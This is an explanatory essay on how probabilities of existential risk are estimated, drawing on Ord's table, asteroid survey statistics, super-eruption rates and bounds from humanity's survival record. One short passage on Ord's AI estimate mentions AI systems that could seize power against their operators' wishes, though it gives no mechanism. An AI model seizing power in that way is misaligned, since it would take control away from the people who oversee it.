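# Comparing the probabilities of existential risks from different causes

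## What the probability figures mean and how they are obtained

An existential risk is the possibility of an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers discuss both natural causes, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, and human causes, such as nuclear war, climate change, an engineered pandemic and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. To compare them, they assign a probability to each, usually for the coming century.

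The philosopher Toby Ord published an influential table of such figures in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview with him, covers most of the table. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe* (2020) gives the combined figure for natural risks, and Michael Aird's commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) gives the figures for miscellaneous human-made risks.

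| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
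| Unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

The rows add up to about 19 per cent, slightly more than 1 in 6, but the figures are too rough for the difference to matter. AI, engineered pandemics and the two miscellaneous rows at the bottom account for 98 per cent of that sum. Multiplying Ord's asteroid figure by a hundred would barely change the total.

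In the book's chapters, Ord reports probabilities that specialists have calculated, such as the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth within a century. The table gives his own estimates, which also account for what would happen next, including whether anyone could deflect the asteroid and whether people could survive on stockpiled food. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the book's arguments need not compel a reader to adopt his numbers. For AI, he multiplies a roughly 50 per cent chance that someone creates something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which gives 1 in 10. This estimate is not based on a count of past events.

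Ord's total of 1 in 6 also reflects his guess that people will recognize the largest dangers and act to reduce them. If humanity mostly kept ignoring the risks, he would put the total at about 1 in 3.

He warns in the table's caption that the estimates show only the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For nuclear war, that means a range from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 330. Aird doubts that even this much precision is warranted. He suggests that after a decade of research, a careful person might still be unsure how many zeros belong at the end of the number. He grants that asteroid estimates rest on real evidence and fairly well-established models. The largest estimates can be too high by a much greater factor than they can be too low, since a risk put at 1 in 10 could turn out to be a thousand times lower but not a hundred times higher.

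Estimates differ widely even for asteroids. Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2022 that the odds of an extinction-level hit in the next century are around 1 in 300 million, according to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, an article by a data scientist. That is 300 times lower than Ord's figure. Some of the gap may arise because Ord's figure includes comets, which are harder to detect than asteroids.

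In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) also changed his earlier view of some risks, judging that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Which catastrophe, and by when

The table gives probabilities of existential catastrophe, but people often repeat them as probabilities of extinction. Wiblin did so when he read the figures out to Ord, and the headline of the data scientist's article does the same. The two events differ, so readers need to know which one a probability refers to in order to interpret it.

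Extinction is the death of all humans. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that this definition needs refining. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early. And if our descendants evolved into a new species, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would not in itself be a cause for concern.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord names two forms besides extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery and a dystopia without escape. Greaves describes a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced society, and a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently. Either outcome could be about as bad as extinction.

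A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide but need not be permanent. There is no standard threshold, so every study has to state its own. David Manheim, for example, asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills 1 billion people (cited in Beard, Rowe and Fox's 2020 review of the field, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*). Roughly seven-eighths of humanity would survive such a disease, and civilisation might recover within decades.

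Some apparent disagreements about probability arise because the estimates are for different events. In a 2003 book, the cosmologist Martin Rees put the odds of a collapse of civilisation at 1 in 2, three times Ord's figure of 1 in 6. But Ord told Lofthouse (2020), in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, that Rees had meant any collapse, including one after which "things might pick up". From conversation with Rees, Ord thought Rees would put the odds of extinction below 1 in 6.

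The AI row is similarly vague. Aird could not tell from the book whether the row covers only systems that seize power against their operators' wishes, or also systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator or destabilise nuclear deterrence as a side effect of doing their job. If it covers only systems that seize power, total AI risk on Ord's view could be higher than 1 in 10.

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which for climate change may come long before most of the deaths. His figure for the next hundred years therefore includes disasters that would pass that point within the period but play out in later centuries.

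### Frequency, chance and credence

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, exactly 1 of them red, and someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and shakes the urn. Over many thousands of draws, about 1 in 100 will come up red, and that proportion is a frequency. A chance is the stable tendency of the urn and the drawing procedure to produce this frequency, and it exists even if nobody ever draws. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this kind of arrangement a "chance setup", meaning a device or part of the world on which someone could run trials, each ending in one of a fixed range of results. A coin toss is a chance setup, and so, roughly, is the stream of asteroids that crosses the Earth's path.

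Anyone who knows what the urn holds will also have a credence, or degree of belief, of 1 in 100 that the next ball will be red.

Now take another urn, whose contents nobody has disclosed. A person might think there is a 90 per cent chance that it contains no red balls and a 10 per cent chance that 10 in every 100 are red. The person would then put the probability of drawing red at a tenth of a tenth, or 1 in 100, the same number as for the first urn. Yet on this reasoning the chance of red in the second urn is either zero or 1 in 10, so the figure of 1 in 100 describes only the person's information.

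Drawing balls from the known urn doesn't change the probability that the next one will be red, which stays at 1 in 100. For the undisclosed urn, drawing a red ball rules out the supposition that there are none and raises the credence that the next ball will be red to 1 in 10. If the first twenty draws produce no red ball, that credence falls to about 1 in 750. Someone else might have given the two suppositions equal weight and started at 1 in 20, and before the first draw no observation could show that either person was wrong.

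This matters a good deal for existential risk, where there are few observations. Beard and colleagues note that in most sciences a researcher's starting credence (the "prior") makes little difference, because evidence soon outweighs it. When evidence is sparse, the result depends much more on the prior.

Some credences can be tested against outcomes. If a weather forecaster gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain on many days, we can check whether it rained on about a sixth of them. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* calls this match between forecasts and outcomes calibration, and distinguishes it from discrimination, which is getting the order of the probabilities right. Nobody can check the calibration of Ord's table this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it. Analysts disagree about whether an impact rate and a credence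 about AI can be put on the same scale, and about when it is justified to rank one uncertain probability above another.

### From a yearly rate to a century

Studies of natural hazards often give a rate per year, whereas Ord's table covers a hundred years. Suppose an event has the same probability *p* in every year, and one year's outcome has no effect on the next. Humanity then gets through a single year without the event with probability 1 − *p*, and through a hundred years with that number multiplied by itself a hundred times. The probability of at least one event in the century is what remains:

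$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{100}$$

Beard and colleagues imagine asteroids of a certain size that strike with a probability of 0.004 a year, or 1 in 250. The probability of a century without a strike is 0.996 to the power of 100, about 0.67, so the probability of at least one strike is about 0.33. Multiplying 0.004 by 100 gives 0.40, which is too high because it counts a century with two strikes twice. The error is negligible for very rare events, so a probability of 1 in 100 million a year comes to about 1 in a million a century.

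Someone who only counts strikes over a short period can also underestimate the danger. In this example, a hundred years of observation would contain no strike two times out of three.

The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is reasonable for asteroids over a few centuries but not for a technology under development. In 2020, Ord said he did not really think a catastrophe from AI or an engineered pandemic could happen the following year; he expected the danger to grow as the technologies matured. Spreading his 1 in 10 estimate for AI evenly over the century would give about 1 in 950 per year, a figure he did not propose and would presumably reject for the early years.

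### How researchers arrive at the figures

Ord's table is one set of estimates among many. Beard and colleagues reviewed the literature and found 67 quantified claims, covering 13 kinds of hazard. Some of the claims concern extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a lesser catastrophe, so the figures would not be directly comparable even if all were sound. Beard and colleagues group the methods behind the claims into four families.

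Analytical arguments use no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. On this argument, humanity probably does not have an enormous future population, because a random draw is unlikely to fall within the first few per cent. Small changes in the assumptions change the result greatly. One version gives a chance of less than 2.5 per cent that humanity dies out within 5,100 years, while another gives a 20 per cent chance that it dies out within the next century.

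Modelling starts from observations. In the simplest case, a researcher counts past events, assumes that the underlying process has not changed, and works out a rate. If the record contains only small events, the researcher may assume that event sizes follow a certain mathematical curve and use it to estimate the probability of a much larger one. To model an unprecedented event, the researcher breaks it into a chain of steps, such as a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, and multiplies their probabilities. A fault tree is a more elaborate version of this method that uses a branching diagram of all the ways a system could fail. A few teams adapt large existing models of the climate or of near-Earth objects, although most such models were not designed to study catastrophes.

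Subjective approaches use one person's opinion or the average of many people's opinions. Structured approaches also use opinions, but add procedures meant to improve them. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer a question, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Prediction markets are another structured approach, but nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would go extinct.

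Of the 66 sources in the review, 45 per cent, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or of other people, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. Such a source can also use a formal model, and the review mentions a fault tree for AI. A modeller can set out the steps to a disaster quite rigorously but have only opinion to go on when estimating the probability of each step.

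Beard and colleagues recommend more use of structured expert judgement, since other sciences use expert judgement successfully where data are thin. But they criticise how it has been used so far. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, yet few of those who published estimates reported any such training or gave a range. On an informal scale for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, every method, including those based on data, scored low on at least one criterion. Simple extrapolation from past events scored low on all but ease of use.

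The estimates in Ord's table rely on these methods to very different degrees. Geologists and astronomers can count eruptions and impacts. Humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries is evidence about natural risk as a whole, including risks nobody has discovered yet. For nuclear war and laboratory accidents, modellers start from past near misses and leaks, then use assumptions to estimate the probability of a full disaster. The review found no estimate for AI that didn't rely on somebody's opinion.

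## Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions: rates from counted events

Of the risks in Ord's table, asteroid impact comes closest to having a probability based on counted events, because astronomers can count both the traces of earlier impacts and the bodies still in orbit. But nobody has ever watched a body more than a kilometre across hit the Earth, so astronomers must infer the rate for the dangerous sizes through a chain of steps, most of which other astronomers can check.

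### From counts to a rate

The main count comes from telescopes. The Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona detected more than 15,000 near-Earth objects between 2013 and 2022. These are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) uses those detections to estimate the total number of near-Earth objects.

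The raw count is too low, because a survey misses objects that are too faint or that never enter the patch of sky under observation. To correct for this, the team filled each type of orbit with imaginary objects and worked out what share of them the survey would have detected. If it would have detected 40 per cent of a certain type and in fact found 40, there are about 100 of them. (The real calculation fits every type at once, with 30 adjustable parameters.)

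Through a telescope, a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. To estimate size from brightness, Nesvorný and colleagues used infrared measurements of 428 objects, since dark bodies absorb more sunlight and glow more strongly in the infrared. They estimated that there are 830 ± 60 objects more than 1 km across and 20,000 ± 2,000 more than 140 metres across. The largest source of error they identified was uncertainty about how reflective the objects are.

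Based on orbital mechanics, a typical object of this kind has about a 1 in 500 million chance of hitting the Earth each year. Multiplying by 830 gives roughly one impact by a body above 1 km every 600,000 years. The full calculation gives an interval of 570,000 to 660,000 years for bodies of that size, and about 20,000 years for bodies above 140 metres.

Craters and small impacts provide a check on the impact rate. The Moon preserves its craters far longer than the Earth does, and a 1 km body makes a lunar crater about 20 km wide, so the team could convert its impact rate into an expected number of craters. The result falls roughly between two standard curves other researchers had drawn from crater counts. The check is loose because young lunar surfaces have too few large craters to count, and the craters on old surfaces may come from a population of impactors that no longer exists.

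Cameras record small bodies as fireballs when they burn up in the atmosphere. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) describes the range from 10 centimetres to 10 metres as the least observed, since telescopes miss most of these bodies and few fall within view of the cameras. Nesvorný and colleagues calculate that a body above 10 metres arrives about every 40 years, but fireball records suggest one every 10 years. They call this difference a problem and suspect that they assumed too high a reflectivity for small asteroids, having measured it only on larger ones. The mismatch hardly affects the figure for kilometre-sized bodies.

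Bodies above 10 km are so rare that astronomers have to extend the counts with a curve. The usual starting point is a power law, in which the rate *N* of impacts by bodies larger than diameter *D* falls off as

$$N(>D) = C\,D^{-b}$$

where *C* sets the overall level and *b* sets how steeply the rate drops. Doubling the diameter divides the rate by 2 to the power *b*. Between 140 metres and 1 km, the rates in *NEOMOD 3* fall from about 47 impacts per million years to 1.6, so *b* is about 1.7. Between 1 km and 5 km they fall from about 1,600 per billion years to 30, and *b* is about 2.5. Someone who fitted the law to the smaller bodies and extended it to 5 km would predict about 100 impacts per billion years, more than three times too many. Nesvorný and colleagues avoid this by fitting a flexible curve instead of a single power law.

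If the steeper slope continues up to 10 km, a body of at least that size hits the Earth about once in 190 million years. There is very little evidence to check this against, because the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, about 65 million years ago, was roughly this size, but one event is compatible with a wide range of rates. A round figure of one impact per 100 million years, or about 1 in 1,000,000 a century, is good enough to work with.

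### Subtracting the asteroids already found

That 1 in 1,000,000 applies only if we know nothing about the paths of individual asteroids. Astronomers have tracked most of the large ones and calculated where they will go over the coming century. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) notes that no asteroid discovered so far has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. The remaining danger comes from undiscovered asteroids. If surveys have found a share *f* of the population, and the rest are as likely to hit as the population average, the probability falls to 1 − *f* times its original value.

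The US space agency's figures, in NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), are 874 known asteroids above 1 km and an estimated 50 still to find, which makes the survey about 95 per cent complete. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) likewise gives more than 95 per cent. (NASA's count of known objects is higher than the 830 that Nesvorný and colleagues estimate for the whole population, but within their margin of error. Both depend on sizes inferred from brightness.)

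Other astronomers are less confident. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Grav and colleagues that puts completeness above 1 km at 88 per cent, and *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) arrives at the same figure from a different survey. The danger comes from the asteroids not yet found, and completeness of 88 per cent leaves 12 per cent of them undiscovered, more than twice the 5 per cent left if completeness is 95 per cent.

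Separate figures for bodies more than 10 km across are scarcer. In *The Precipice*, Ord reported that astronomers had found more than 99 per cent of them, out of a total of about four. With so few objects, the percentage expresses how confident astronomers are that none is missing. That confidence is reasonable because a 10 km asteroid reflects a hundred times as much sunlight as an equally dark 1 km asteroid at the same distance.

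| Diameter | Average interval between impacts | Probability per century before correction | Share found | Probability per century from undiscovered asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 140 m | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 | 45% | 1 in 360 |
| Above 1 km | 640,000 years | 1 in 6,400 | 95% | 1 in 120,000 |
| Above 10 km | 100 million years (round figure) | 1 in 1,000,000 | over 99% | below 1 in 100 million |

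With completeness at 88 per cent, the last figure in the middle row would be about 1 in 53,000.

The correction assumes that undiscovered asteroids resemble the discovered ones, which is only partly true. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* points out that surveys favour bright objects on nearly circular orbits close to the plane of the planets. Nugent and colleagues doubt that surveys have missed a whole population on very different orbits, because estimates of the impact rate have stayed broadly similar since the 1940s even though the number of known objects has grown enormously.

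The correction also leaves out most comets. A long-period comet spends nearly all its time far from the Sun, where no survey can catalogue it. It can arrive at three times the speed of a typical asteroid, with nine times the energy for the same mass. Once the known asteroids above 10 km are excluded, comets may well make up most of the remaining risk at that size.

Nugent and colleagues estimated the impact rate by a more direct method than *NEOMOD 3*. They simulated 5 million objects over 150 years and found that three hit the Earth. Scaled to a real population of about 22,800 objects above 140 metres, this gives 9 impacts per 100,000 years. They show how much the result would change with one hit more or fewer, but the uncertainty from such a small count is wider than that. A standard 95 per cent interval around three hits runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be anywhere from about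 2 to 27 impacts per 100,000 years.

They compare their figure with seven others, going back to 1941, and conclude that the estimates have remained roughly constant. The highest is 50 times the lowest, though three of the four most recent lie between 4 and 9 per 100,000 years. Calculations that use similar data agree more closely. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) covers near misses like the one expected in April 2029, when the asteroid Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth. It estimates that bodies larger than 420 metres make such passes once every 4,620 years, whereas Farnocchia and Chodas calculated once every 7,500 years in 2021. The difference comes partly from a 10 per cent disagreement about the number of objects and partly from how the calculations treat the Earth's gravity.

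### How new observations moved the figure for asteroid 2024 YR4

An impact rate describes asteroids as a group. Once astronomers have found a particular asteroid, they can also estimate the probability that it will hit Earth, and that estimate can change from one night to the next.

A survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to cause severe local damage but not to threaten humanity. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the estimated probability that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose to 2.3 per cent and then, on 18 February 2025, to 3.1 per cent, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The next night's observations cut the estimate to 1.5 per cent, and the following night's cut it to 0.28 per cent. It had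 fallen to 0.004 per cent by 24 February, when the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its *Final Notification* (2025). The European Space Agency's separate estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent and fell to 0.001 per cent, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

Meanwhile the estimated probability that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose from 0.8 per cent to 1.7 per cent that February, and later to 4.3 per cent. It stayed there for months because the asteroid had become too faint for telescopes on the ground. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it again on 18 and 26 February 2026, and NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact.

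*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers behind this and shows why an impact probability can rise before it falls to zero. The team describes the asteroid's position on the day of the encounter by its distance from the Earth along a particular line. On the 2025 data, the best estimate of that distance was 269,000 km, with a standard error of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, the asteroid had to be between 257,870 and 260,500 km away. A bell curve with that centre and spread has 4.2 per cent of its area in this range, in line with the published probability.

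Suppose further observations left the best estimate at 269,000 km, which is a miss, and only reduced the error. At an error of 10,000 km, the probability rises to 6.5 per cent, because the curve has become narrower and taller and the band still lies under a high part of it. At 5,000 km, the probability falls to about 3 per cent. At 2,000 km, it is about 0.001 per cent, because the band is now more than four standard errors from the centre.

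The Webb observations moved the best estimate to 280,610 km and cut the error to 720 km, which put the band 28 standard errors from the estimate. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre.

The probability of an Earth impact had changed in the same way a year earlier. While it was still rising, ESA (2025) explained that the Earth was filling a larger fraction of a shrinking region of possible asteroid positions, and that the probability would quickly drop to zero if the region shrank until it no longer included the Earth. The rise therefore did not mean that an impact was coming. If the calculations are sound, about 3 of every 100 asteroids that reach a probability of 3.1 per cent will hit the Earth, and the probability for the other 97 will fall to zero.

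NASA stressed in 2026 that its knowledge of the orbit had improved and that the orbit had not shifted. The asteroid was always going to miss, so the 3.1 per cent was a credence, like the one about the undisclosed urn. It was an unusually good credence because it rested on a thoroughly tested theory of motion, and a few more nights of observation settled the question.

### Whether an impact would end humanity

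The probability of extinction by an impact is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{extinction by impact}) = P(\text{impact}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{impact})$$

The second factor is the probability that everyone dies, given that the impact happens. Crater counts and sky surveys bear only on the first.

Researchers have a fair idea of what a very large impact would do to the planet. Nugent and colleagues list dust that cools the climate, fires started by falling debris on several continents, acid rain and heavy metal poisoning. In some cases the dust could block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis, which would cause a mass extinction. Researchers base models of these effects on old impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests, because there has been no large impact in recorded history. The models also tend to leave out what people would do, and the extinction of the dinosaurs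 is a poor guide to that because dinosaurs had no warning or stored food.

Uncertainty about this second factor, the chance that an impact would kill everyone, can easily be much larger than uncertainty about the impact rate. Suppose astronomers know the rate of impacts above 10 km to within a factor of 2 either way, so that the probability of one is between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 per century. One analyst thinks such an impact would certainly kill everyone, and another puts the chance at 1 in 100. The probability of extinction then ranges from 1 in 200 million to 1 in 500,000, a factor of 400, of which the impact rate contributes only a factor of 4. A disagreement of this kind could explain much of the gap between Ord's asteroid estimate and Salotti's.

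The risk also depends on how small an impactor could be and still kill everyone. Impacts above 5 km are more than five times as frequent as impacts above 10 km, and those above 1 km are about 300 times as frequent on the same curve. If an impact above 1 km had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, undiscovered asteroids of that size would contribute about 1 in 120 million per century. That is close to the upper limit for undiscovered asteroids above 10 km, which assumes that every impact of that size would be fatal. As astronomers search more thoroughly for the largest asteroids, the total risk depends more on whether people could survive the smaller impacts.

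Deflection might prevent some impacts. NASA's DART spacecraft changed the speed of an asteroid moon about 150 metres across by 2.6 millimetres per second. With years or decades of warning, a similar mission could push a body of that size off course. A 10 km asteroid of the same density has about 300,000 times the mass, so it would be much harder to deflect.

### Comparisons with other causes of death

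Nugent and colleagues also compare impacts with more familiar dangers. They find that, over an average human lifetime of 71 years, an asteroid larger than 140 metres is more likely to hit the Earth than a given person is to be struck by lightning. At their rate, the probability of an impact in that time is about 1 in 150. Based on the American data they use, an individual has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of being struck by lightning.

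The first probability is for an impact anywhere on Earth, which might well happen over an empty ocean and kill nobody, while the second is for a lightning strike on one particular person. Lightning strikes about 277 people a year in the United States alone, so a strike on somebody, somewhere, is practically certain. The team acknowledges this difference and says it wanted to show how likely people are to witness an impact in their lifetime. It plots the chance of dying if the event happens on a separate axis. For asteroids, it draws a very long error bar there and gives no average, because an average would hide the rare impacts that could affect the whole world.

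Chapman and Morrison had made a fairer comparison in 1994, between one person's chance of dying from an impact and the same person's chance of dying by murder, in a fireworks accident or from botulism. The outcome is the same in every case, so the probabilities can be compared directly.

Even so, their comparison doesn't measure extinction risk. Suppose one hazard kills 80 people every year and another kills 8 billion people once in 100 million years. In a population of 8 billion, each gives an individual the same yearly chance of dying, 1 in 100 million, but only the second could end humanity. Nugent and colleagues considered comparing impacts with other planet-wide events, such as supervolcanic eruptions, but decided most readers wouldn't find this helpful.

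### Very large eruptions

Researchers estimate eruption rates, too, by counting past events, fitting a relation between size and frequency, and using it to find the rate of the largest. A super-eruption is usually defined as one that ejects at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material, or on an older scale at least 1,000 cubic kilometres. Decker (1990), in *How often does a Minoan eruption occur?*, estimated that eruptions in the top category of the older scale happen about once every 50,000 years, which is a probability of about 1 in 500 per century.

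In *The global magnitude–frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) analysed a global database of eruptions and found a much shorter time between super-eruptions. Their best estimate is one every 17,000 years, with a 95 per cent interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. This is a chance of about 1 in 170 per century, with a range from about 1 in 480 to 1 in 52, and Decker's figure lies just outside that range.

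Much of the difference comes from how they treated eruptions missing from the record. Erosion, later eruptions and the sea remove or hide volcanic deposits, so geologists are more likely to have missed older eruptions. If geologists have found only a third of the eruptions from some period, dividing the period by the number found makes the average interval between eruptions three times too long. Rougier and colleagues allowed for this under-recording and for the rounding of eruption magnitudes in the records.

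Astronomers also have incomplete counts, but they can correct for the missing objects more directly than volcanologists can. They know where a telescope was pointing and how faint an object it could detect, so they can calculate what it must have missed. Volcanologists have to use the pattern of what remains in the geological record to infer how much is missing.

There are also very few super-eruptions to count. Geologists generally recognise two in the past 100,000 years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago and at Taupō in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago. Even if the record were complete, two events in that time would be compatible with any average interval from about 14,000 to about 400,000 years. Data on smaller eruptions help to narrow this range, but only if the curve fitted to them also holds for the largest eruptions. The asteroid data show that such extrapolations can be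 far wrong.

Volcanologists also lack an equivalent of the sky survey, which can show that most large asteroids will miss the Earth this century. They cannot examine the world's volcanoes and rule out eruptions at 95 per cent of them, so they have to use the long-run eruption rate as their estimate for the coming century.

Ord's 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanic eruptions is far below any of these rates because most such eruptions would probably not be existential catastrophes. If one eruption occurs every 17,000 years, his figure implies that about 1 in 60 would be an existential catastrophe. If one occurs every 50,000 years, it implies about 1 in 20. Humans survived both Toba and Taupō, but this is weak evidence for choosing between those fractions, because the chance of surviving both would have been about 97 per cent at 1 in 60 and 90 per cent at 1 in 20.

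## Humanity's survival and particle colliders: upper bounds from what has not happened

Humanity has survived about 200,000 years of impacts, eruptions, diseases and any natural hazards that nobody has identified yet, which limits how high the total risk of extinction from natural causes can plausibly be. Physicists have made a similar argument about particle colliders. If certain collisions could destroy a planet, natural collisions of the same kind would probably have destroyed the Moon long ago. Both arguments give only an upper bound, and the true probability may be just under it or many orders of magnitude lower.

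### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that natural extinction has the same small probability *r* in every year. For small *r*, the probability of surviving *T* years is then very nearly

$$P(\text{survival}) = e^{-rT}$$

If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 10 per cent. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would be about one in a million. The team concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The risk need not be constant, because the same calculation limits its average over the whole period.

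The result depends on when the record starts. Fossils from Ethiopia date anatomically modern humans to about 195,000 years ago, and a more recent find in Morocco dates them to about 315,000, though its skull has some more primitive features. The team also tries starting from the split from the Neanderthals and from the origin of the genus *Homo*. The table shows the team's results converted from years to centuries.

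| Start of the record | Length | Risk per century that leaves a 10% chance of survival | Risk per century that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopia) | 200,000 years | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Modern humans (Morocco) | 315,000 years | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 430 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

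Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 for the next hundred years. The first bound, 1 in 870, is slightly higher, so on its own it cannot place natural risks below nuclear war or any other risk put at 1 in 1,000. Both this bound and the stricter 1 in 140 can place natural extinction below risks put at 1 in 30 or 1 in 10.

The record of the whole genus would settle the comparison with nuclear war, but it is less clearly relevant because a genus can survive while species within it die out. Several human species died out during those 2 million years, including *Homo habilis* after about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* after more than 1.7 million. The lifespans of extinct species are also evidence about the risk. The median lifespan for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant extinction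 rate, this implies a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 a century, the same as Ord's figure for all natural risks together.

Other records also suggest that extinction is rare. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives a typical species about a 1 in 5,600 chance of extinction per century. Palaeontologists have identified 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Super-eruptions happen perhaps once every 17,000 years, much more often than the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year allows for human extinction. If the bound is right, at most about a fifth of them can be fatal to humanity.

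The 10 per cent in these calculations is the chance of surviving so long at a given risk. The chance that the risk is really that high is different, because it also depends on what someone believed beforehand. Someone who starts by treating every yearly rate as equally plausible will end up 10 per cent confident that the risk exceeds 1 in 87,000 a year. Someone who starts by giving equal weight to each order of magnitude from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 will end up less than 1 per cent confident of this.

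The survival record concerns only extinction, whereas Ord's table covers every kind of existential catastrophe. Civilisation did not exist for most of the past 200,000 years, so humanity's survival is weak evidence about whether a natural disaster could cause its collapse without recovery.

Second, the bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. A natural disease might once have wiped out a single isolated population, but now it could travel by air, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest using the bound to calculate how much modern conditions would have to increase a risk for it to reach a given level. For a natural disease to pose an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 a year, modern life must have multiplied the danger by at least 14, using their most cautious bound, or at least 870, using the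 bound based on the survival of the genus Homo. Manheim, cited by Beard and colleagues, is more doubtful about natural pandemics and finds considerable uncertainty in how past patterns relate to present risk.

### Can survivors learn from their own survival?

If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to study the record, so anyone who does study it will find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the world was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), named for the histories that nobody could observe, argues that people who rely on observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers.

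In one example, a super-eruption has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in each period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Each period therefore has a 50 per cent chance of no eruption and a 5 per cent chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors would see eruptions in only 5 out of 55 periods, or 1 in 11, although the true probability is 5.5 times as high.

To estimate how much this problem could weaken the bound, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that early humans had to pass a further step, such as language or science, before anyone could examine the record. They then recalculated the bound given that humans had reached this step before dying out. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bound weakens from 1 in 87,000 a year to at most about 1 in 53,000 a year, or about 1 in 530 a century, however slow the step is.

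The effect is small because survivors in a very dangerous world would have a short history. If human species typically lasted 1,000 years and science took a million years to appear on average, hardly any species would develop science. Those that did would usually do so within a few thousand years, so their scientists would not find 200,000 years of ancestors.

This reply fails if science always takes a fixed time to appear, say 200,000 years. Every scientist would then find at least that much history, whatever the risk. The team considers such a rigid timetable implausible. With one extinction every 10,000 years on average, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million. (The paper gives 1 in 200 million, but the formula gives about 1 in 500 million.) One would need great confidence to say that science was even less likely than that to appear early. The archaeological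 record also suggests that the timing could vary. Modern behaviour was widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are traces of art and advanced tools in Africa from 164,000 years ago.

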